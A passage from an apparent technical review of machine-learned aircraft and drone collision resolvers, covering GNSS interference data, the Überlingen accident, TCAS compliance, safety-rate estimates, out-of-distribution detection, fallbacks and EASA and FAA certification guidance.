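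IATA, the airlines' trade association, uses pooled recorded flight data to track how often aircraft lose GPS (IATA, 2026). The rate rose from 28.1 events per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 39.9 in 2023 and 56.1 in 2024. The provisional figure for 2025 is 57.1, or about one event per 18 flights. IATA had earlier estimated 59, according to Business Today's *IATA sounds alert on GPS jamming spike* (2025).

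Between 2023 and 2025, reports of jamming in IATA's incident database rose by 67% and reports of spoofing by 193%, according to Engineering News' *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation*. The rate of GPS loss in the flight data rose by only 43% over the same period. Part of the difference may come from crews reporting more often, and part from spoofing that never makes the receiver lose its position. GPS World's *IATA sounds alarm over rising GNSS interference* gives a count of 1,951 cases in India between November 2023 and November 2025, but the count began when the regulator made reporting mandatory, so it can't be used to measure any earlier trend.

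Different ways of counting also give very different totals. A Swiss tracking service counts about 900 affected flights a day worldwide, according to Hunt (2026), in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*. That is about 1% of the roughly 100,000 daily airline flights. IATA's rate would mean about 5,700 events a day, but one flight can have several events, and a receiver can lose GPS for reasons other than interference. Governments around the Baltic counted nearly 123,000 affected flights in the first four months of 2025, according to TRT World's *Russian GPS jamming disrupted 123,000 flights over Baltic airspace*. That is about 1,000 a day, more than the Swiss service's worldwide figure.

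The interference rate depends even more on location than on the method of counting. In the Baltic region, an average of 27.4% of flights experienced interference in April 2025. Zongo and Wei's safety filter for drones would be worth running permanently only if more than about a fifth of episodes were under attack. The Baltic was above that level, but a typical region is probably well below it. The comparison is rough because the attack they studied falsified drone positions, while most of the Baltic interference was jamming of airliners.

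GPS interference can also last many minutes and affect dozens of aircraft at once. In one incident over the Netherlands, about 50 aircraft had GPS problems for some 20 minutes, and seven bound for Schiphol reported disruption, according to IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026). All of them landed safely using other navigation systems, and Dutch air traffic control saw no safety risk. Zongo and colleagues' drones received bad data in runs of a second or two at moderate corruption rates. In their setting, a 20-minute disruption would affect 1,200 consecutive decisions by every aircraft in the area.

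Spoofing can also cause much larger errors than the experiments simulated. Hunt cites FAA guidance that the cockpit map can show an aircraft miles from its actual path. An error of one nautical mile is about 30 times the 60-metre limit in the drone studies. Radar or inertial navigation can expose an error that large in an airliner's position. A 60-metre error in a drone's position might go unnoticed and never enter the records, although it is more than half the 100-metre separation minimum in those studies.

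To estimate risk, an engineer would multiply the share of flights that meet interference by the share of those flights on which the resolver fails. If 6% of flights met interference and the resolver failed on one in 10,000 of them, there would be six failures per million flights. If it failed on one in 100, there would be 600. Operational records can narrow down the 6%, but the failure rate has to come from experiments that reproduce real interference.

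### Ordinary position and wind errors

Satellite positions are normally far more accurate than most of the experiments assumed. The US government's 2020 performance standard for civil GPS limits the worldwide average horizontal error to 8 metres, 95% of the time, excluding errors from the receiver and its surroundings. The 500-metre errors that Badea and colleagues simulated for airliners are closer to those of a distant radar than to those of a working GPS receiver.

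Each ADS-B message includes a code for how accurate the aircraft's position is. Researchers could use recorded messages to measure how often and for how long accuracy drops, then replay that pattern in a simulator. But the code comes from the aircraft's own equipment, so a spoofed receiver may report a false position with a good accuracy code.

Wind forecasts a few hours ahead typically differ from the winds that airliners measure in cruise by around 5 m/s, or 10 knots. The smallest error that Pham and colleagues simulated (about 8 knots) is therefore close to what occurs on an ordinary day. The largest (40 knots) did the most harm but would be rare. But real wind errors affect all the aircraft in an area in a similar way, while Pham and colleagues drew theirs at random for the ownship alone.

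### Überlingen

Accident records can show how two sources of instructions interfere with each other. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. Both had been at 36,000 feet on crossing courses. The sequence of events, as the German accident investigators reconstructed it, was:

| Time before the collision | Event |
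|---|---|
| 50 seconds | TCAS, the on-board collision avoidance system, alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 seconds | The controller in Zurich tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 seconds | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 seconds | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 13 seconds | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent by radio, and the controller misses it |

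The Boeing followed TCAS and the Tupolev followed the controller, so both descended. The controller was handling two workstations alone, and maintenance work had disabled part of his conflict warning system. TCAS did not send its instructions to the ground, so he did not know that his instruction contradicted them.

The effect on separation can be estimated from the response that TCAS assumes, which begins within 5 seconds and reaches 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second). In the remaining 31 seconds, each aircraft would move about 775 feet vertically, ignoring the time needed to build up vertical speed.

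| What the crews do | Vertical separation when the paths cross |
|---|---|
| Both follow TCAS | About 1,550 feet |
| The Boeing follows TCAS, the Tupolev stays level | About 775 feet |
| Both descend at the same rate | 0 feet |

An aircraft that ignored TCAS and stayed level would have been much less dangerous than one that followed an instruction contradicting it. Simulations in which uncooperative aircraft hold their course therefore leave out the more dangerous case.

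TCAS had accurate data and gave the two aircraft coordinated advice. The collision resulted from an instruction from outside the system. A learned resolver on the ground would be in the controller's position and could make the same mistake if it acted late and without TCAS data. International rules now state explicitly that pilots must follow TCAS when it contradicts a controller. A ground resolver would need to know when TCAS had issued an instruction and stop instructing those aircraft.

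### How often pilots follow collision avoidance instructions

A single accident can't show how often crews depart from TCAS instructions, but radar records can. Kuchar and Drumm, of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, examined responses to TCAS climb and descend instructions in the Boston area in a 2007 article:

- 13% of responses were as fast and as strong as TCAS assumes.
- 63% were in the right direction but slower or weaker.
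- 24% were in the opposite direction.

Kuchar and Drumm thought that some of the pilots who moved the opposite way had seen the other aircraft and judged the instruction unnecessary. The figures are nearly 20 years old and come from one busy area, so they may not describe current crews. They also don't apply directly to controllers' instructions, which usually arrive earlier and are normally acknowledged by radio.

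The Boston records are a reason not to assume full compliance in training. In a test based on them, most aircraft would respond slowly or weakly and some would move the wrong way. The proportions would be realistic, but only running the test would show whether a network can recover when an aircraft it has told to climb starts to descend.

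## What the evidence means for putting a learned resolver into service

Before approving a learned resolver, a regulator would need an estimate of how often it will fail in service, the conditions in which that estimate holds, and a plan for all other conditions. The experiments so far provide only some of this, in part because each one simulates little flying.

### How much flying the experiments contain

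In Zongo and Wei's tests, about 65 drones per episode each fly about 10 km at 20 m/s, which takes 500 seconds. An episode therefore contains about 9 flight hours, and the 100 episodes at each error level contain about 900. Even if a resolver had no near mid-air collisions (NMACs, here approaches within 100 metres) in 900 hours, we could be 95% confident only that its rate is below one per 300 hours. On accurate data, the unfiltered policy had two NMACs in about 900 hours, or one per 450 hours, but with so few events the true rate could plausibly be as high as one per 140 hours.

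The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, has a target of 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour from en route mid-air collisions in each dimension (along the route, across it and vertically). That is one per 200 million hours, and the drones' NMAC rate is about 440,000 times as high. But most NMACs are not collisions, and small drones carry no people.

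If drones 2 metres across pass each other at the same altitude and at random distances, 2% of the passes within 100 metres would be collisions. One NMAC per 450 hours would then mean one collision per 22,500 hours. If one collision in 1,000 killed somebody on the ground, there would be one fatal accident per 22 million hours, nine times the target rate. If one in 10,000 did, the policy would just meet the target. Both shares are guesses, and the 2% depends on how the resolver fails. A resolver that usually falls a few metres short of the minimum separation would cause far fewer collisions, while an attacker steering drones together could cause many more.

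Air taxis have less margin for error because nearly every collision would be fatal. Aziz and Wei's transformer had roughly one NMAC, an approach within 500 feet, per 13,000 flights, or one per 6,500 hours if each flight lasts half an hour. Air taxis 15 metres across would collide in about a tenth of such passes, so without on-board collision avoidance the rate of fatal accidents would be about 3,000 times the target.

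Nobody can close this gap by flying and counting accidents, because demonstrating the target directly would take 600 million hours without a fatal accident. That is 66 million of Zongo and Wei's episodes, or about 200 years of flying for 1,000 drones that each fly eight hours a day. A safety case therefore has to rely on more common events, such as losses of separation, and on measured estimates of how often those events lead to worse ones.

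The overall NMAC rate also depends on the mix of conditions. Zongo and Wei's unfiltered policy had 0.31 NMACs per episode when the position errors were half their maximum size, compared with 0.02 on accurate data. If 5% of flight hours had errors that large, those hours would account for about 45% of all NMACs. Not using the policy during those hours, or handling them differently, might improve safety more than any change to the policy's behaviour in ordinary conditions.

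### Drawing the limits of use

An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which a system is approved to operate. According to Stefani (2026), European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidance requires an applicant to show that the ODD is complete, meaning that tests cover all relevant operating conditions inside it.

A good starting point for setting a learned resolver's operational design domain (ODD) is a cross-test grid, with a row for each training setting and a column for each test setting. Based on Groot and colleagues' grid, a cautious designer might limit the network trained at 2,000 drones per square nautical mile to densities of 100 or more, because it lost its advantage over the geometric method at 25 and 50. The upper limit would have to be below 300, the highest density tested, so in this case the training density is a poor guide to both ends of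 the ODD.

The limit should also leave a margin inside the last condition that tested well, because performance can collapse between one tested condition and the next. In Li and colleagues' simulations, the table-based system's rate of near mid-air collisions rose elevenfold when take-offs went from 40 to 60 per square kilometre per hour. Tests at only those two traffic levels would not show where between them the collapse began.

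Testing one condition at a time isn't enough. In the Singapore experiments by Pham and colleagues, extra traffic and position errors together reduced performance twice as much as the sum of their separate effects. Six kinds of departure from training at five levels each give 15,625 combinations. Simulating 900 flight hours for each would take 14 million hours and would still only bound the NMAC rate in each combination at one per 300 hours. Testing every pair of conditions is practical, since it takes at most 375 combinations and about 340,000 hours, but it would miss failures that need three conditions at once.

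Another difficulty is that an operator describes conditions in terms of airspace, while a network receives a list of numbers. EASA's 2024 concept paper covers both the operational domain and the operational design domain (ODD). *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) argues that EASA gives only limited guidance on translating assumptions about the whole system into requirements for the network and its development.

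Zongo and colleagues' network accepts at most five intruders within 500 metres. If drones are spread at random over one altitude, more than five are within range about 0.3% of the time at 6 drones per square nautical mile, and 6% of the time at 12. Doubling the density therefore makes the network leave out at least one aircraft about 20 times as often. An ODD that states only an average density would not capture this, especially if traffic bunches up around a depot.

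### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Stated limits help only if the operator can tell when traffic or data have crossed them. Some limits, such as the number of aircraft nearby, are easy to check, but an observation can be unfamiliar without breaking any of them. An out-of-distribution detector estimates whether an observation is unlike the training data, for example by measuring its distance from the closest training examples or how much several separately trained networks disagree about it. *CoDANN II*, a joint report by the regulator EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, includes such detection in the safety assessment and discusses runtime monitoring for a system that detects other aircraft visually.

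False alarms quickly become a problem when a detector monitors a policy that decides every second. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of familiar observations, each drone gets about five false alarms in a 500-second flight. At that rate, if one observation in 1,000 is truly unfamiliar and the detector catches 95% of those, about 91% of its alarms would still be false. To keep false alarms to one per ten flights, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than 1 in 5,000 familiar observations.

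Designers can reduce false alarms by waiting for several in a row. This helps less than it would if the errors were independent, because consecutive observations are nearly identical, and it uses up time. Some departures from training also can't be recognised from a single observation, however good the detector:

| Departure from training | What could reveal it |
|---|---|
| Traffic denser than in training | A count of nearby aircraft |
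| A false position that jumps | Two successive reports compared with the reported speed |
| A lost track | The age of the last message |
| An aircraft that refuses to give way | Several seconds of its movement |
| A false position that drifts slowly | A position source independent of GNSS |

An alarm also doesn't mean the network is about to make a mistake. In the 2025 experiments by Vlaskin and colleagues, the policy trained on exact positions did nearly as well on noisy ones. A detector that flagged the noise would replace a working network with a fallback that might be worse. Conversely, Zongo and Wei's simulated attacker makes dangerous traffic look well separated, which is the most familiar kind of traffic, so a detector might not flag it.

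The network's own value estimate is a poor substitute for a detector. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching case about a trial of a learned system, proposes showing this estimate to the controller as a real-time confidence signal. The estimate predicts future reward, assuming that the observation is correct. It can be low in difficult traffic that the network handles well, and high when the data fail to show a threat. It is also learned in training, so it is least reliable in the situations that a detector is supposed to catch.

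None of the resolver studies described so far reports how often such a detector misses unfamiliar traffic or raises false alarms. Researchers could measure both by running a detector during the cross-tests and counting how many NMACs came without a warning early enough to act on.

### A fallback with its own sources of data

When an alarm is correct, a fallback has to keep the aircraft apart from wherever the network left them. Two of Zongo and Wei's drones on a right-angle collision course detect each other about 18 seconds before they would meet. A simple fallback could slow one drone by 2.57 m/s each second until it reaches 7.5 m/s, the lowest speed allowed. If the other drone holds its speed, braking has to begin about 10.5 seconds before the crossing to keep them 100 metres apart. That leaves about seven seconds to raise the alarm and switch to the fallback, and a detector that waits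 for five alarms in a row would take most of that time.

The fallback also needs a right-of-way rule that every aircraft follows, such as giving way to traffic from the right, so that the two drones don't both brake.

A fallback based on MVP would fail along with the network if the positions were wrong. Zongo and colleagues make the same point about control barrier functions, which often need the true positions. Zongo and Wei's action filter uses this kind of safety condition. Failures with a shared cause can remove most of the benefit of a second layer of protection. If the network and its fallback each fail independently in one encounter in 1,000, both fail in one in a million. If a GNSS fault also occurs in one encounter in 1,000 and makes both fail half of the time, both fail in about one encounter in 2,000, which is 500 times as often.

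Small drones have several possible sources of protection that don't need GNSS:

- Barometric altimeters can keep drones in separate altitude layers.
- Radio signals between drones can measure the distance between them directly.
- Cameras or a ground radar can detect aircraft that broadcast nothing or broadcast a false position.
- Inertial sensors can carry the last good position forward for a short time.

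Inertial sensors can track a drone's position accurately only for a short time. A constant accelerometer error of 0.05 m/s² produces a position error of 10 metres after 20 seconds and 90 metres after a minute. Sensors of this quality could track a drone's position through one encounter but not through a 20-minute disruption like the one over the Netherlands. They also can't correct the false positions that the drone's neighbours broadcast.

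Observation filtering, which appeared to worsen performance on accurate data, doesn't supply independent information either, and it protects only against errors up to the size its designer assumed. Zongo and Wei think that certification might favour action filtering, despite its poor results, because it has a formal guarantee. But that guarantee depends on how accurately the filter predicts the next second. Their filter assumes that the intruder keeps its speed and heading, while in the simulation every intruder can change speed and routes turn at waypoints.

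### Handing traffic back to a controller

Airliners have more time, and a controller is an obvious fallback. Suppose two airliners at 450 knots are five minutes from a right-angle collision when a detector flags the traffic as unfamiliar. The following times are assumptions, not measurements:

- The alarm has to persist for two of Brittain and Wei's 12-second decision cycles, which takes 24 seconds.
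- The controller takes 60 seconds to find the conflict, choose a turn and transmit it.
- The crew takes 15 seconds to start turning.

The aircraft starts to turn with 3 minutes 21 seconds left, and a 16° turn is enough to keep the 5 NM minimum. So there is time for one conflict. But a fault that affects the whole sector can leave several. If four pairs are in the same position and the controller deals with them one at a time, the result is different:

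| Pair | Time left when the aircraft starts to turn | Turn needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 min 21 s | 16° |
| 2 | 2 min 21 s | 23° |
| 3 | 1 min 21 s | 41° |
| 4 | 21 s | Already closer than 5 NM |

The table treats turns as instant. Allowing for the time an airliner needs to turn would raise the third figure to more than 60°. For the later pairs, a controller would probably have one aircraft climb instead if the next level were free, since climbing 1,000 feet at 2,000 feet per minute takes half a minute. If the alarm came only two minutes before the collision, the first pair would be in the same situation as the fourth.

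The outcome therefore depends mostly on how many conflicts the network leaves open. A resolver that met the NATS standard for trainee controllers would rarely leave conflicts that need urgent action, while one that relies on its own later corrections may leave many. Researchers could measure this with existing simulators by switching the network off at random moments, letting every aircraft continue as it was, and counting the losses of separation in the next five minutes. A controller could realistically take over only if that count were usually zero or one.

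The same assumed steps take 99 seconds, so a controller can't be the fallback for drones that detect each other 18 seconds before a collision.

### What regulators ask for

EASA's recent documents address most of these points in general terms. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes assurance as evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. It suggests that authorities ask applicants:

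- whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions
- how they will detect data drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment
- whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations as well as normal ones

The paper also lists override and recovery as parts of human oversight, and warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. The switch-off test above is one way to answer the paper's question about the human role. The paper sets no numerical limits for detector errors, takeover times or accident rates, although EASA insists that AI must not lower safety expectations.

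EASA's four levels of AI also classify the same network differently depending on its use. A resolver that only advises a controller would be Level 1, one that acts under a controller's oversight would be Level 2, and one that drones use to separate themselves with little or no human intervention would be Level 3.

EASA's rules for AI in aviation are unfinished. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA has yet to publish its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation, and was scheduled for 2026 according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* (2025). EASA's terms of reference list air traffic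 service providers, controllers and providers of drone traffic services among the affected parties.

In June, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of its concept paper, extending its technical guidance to reinforcement learning and to Level 3, and took comments until 12 August. A developer of a learned resolver therefore has draft guidance but no settled requirements.

In the United States, the FAA has mostly learned from individual applications instead of writing general standards first. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* requires evidence that an AI system is safe before it is used in aviation. The FAA acknowledges on its *Technical Discipline* page that traditional design assurance can't provide that evidence for machine learning. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government research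 report that covers collision avoidance, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

*FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports that the roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which keeps adapting and may become less safe as it does. All the resolvers in the earlier sections could run as learned AI. Developers may want to update them often, but according to passages quoted by Unmanned Airspace, having to assure the safety of each new version limits how often they can. Brittain and colleagues' network adapted to new layouts in 15 to 20 minutes, but producing the new safety evidence would take far longer than the retraining.

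British rules have a similar gap. The UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* states that current certification specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover machine learning.

### Three ways to use a learned resolver

One option is to let the network control traffic, train it on as wide a range of conditions as possible and monitor it in service. The evidence for broad training is good. Fremond and colleagues cut critical safety violations to a third by training on several disturbances together. Policies trained with Panda and colleagues' curriculum completed at least 99% of missions under an attack absent from training. Broad training also keeps the main benefit of a learned resolver, the ability to handle more traffic than people can. But designers have to anticipate the disturbances, and training against the wrong one can make performance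 worse, as it did for the conventional robust policies that Panda and colleagues tested under spoofing. This option therefore depends on the detector and the fallback, which are the least tested parts.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to this option for a different reason. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it considers systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they work. An attention network with thousands of weights would have difficulty meeting that standard, however well it scored.

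Using the network only to advise controllers suits the state of the evidence, because a poor suggestion does little harm if the controller recognises and rejects it. EASA warns, however, that people can over-trust a system's outputs as well as under-trust them, and a controller who accepts nearly everything provides little protection. Controllers also couldn't review advice as often as the networks in the experiments make decisions. If the network gave fewer, longer-lasting instructions to allow for this, it would no longer be the policy that researchers tested.

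The remaining option keeps a verified method in control and lets the network adjust it. In the MAHALO trial, reinforcement learning set the separation distance and look-ahead time that MVP used. If the network were limited to whole-number values, from 5 to 10 NM and from 2 to 10 minutes, there would be 54 possible settings. Engineers could test every setting in the same traffic, and an unfamiliar input could at worst lead the network to choose a poor one. EASA's principle that the assurance effort should match the degree of reliance on the AI also favours this design.

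This protection holds only if the network's influence is actually limited. Li and colleagues' system added a learned correction to a table's scores, and a large enough correction can overturn any choice the table makes. A method that is safe at every fixed setting may also be unsafe if the network switches between settings every few seconds, so engineers would have to test the switching too. The verified method also still has its own faults. With positions that are three seconds old, MVP can steer two drones into each other at any setting that relies on those positions.

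Of the three, adjusting a verified method relies least on untested parts and seems the most defensible first use for airliners, with advising controllers a close second. Both give up some of the capacity that makes learned resolvers attractive. Drones can't rely on advice because no controller could act on it in time, so their choice is between a limited network and a freer one with better monitoring. Either way, they would need a way to stay apart that still works when GNSS fails.
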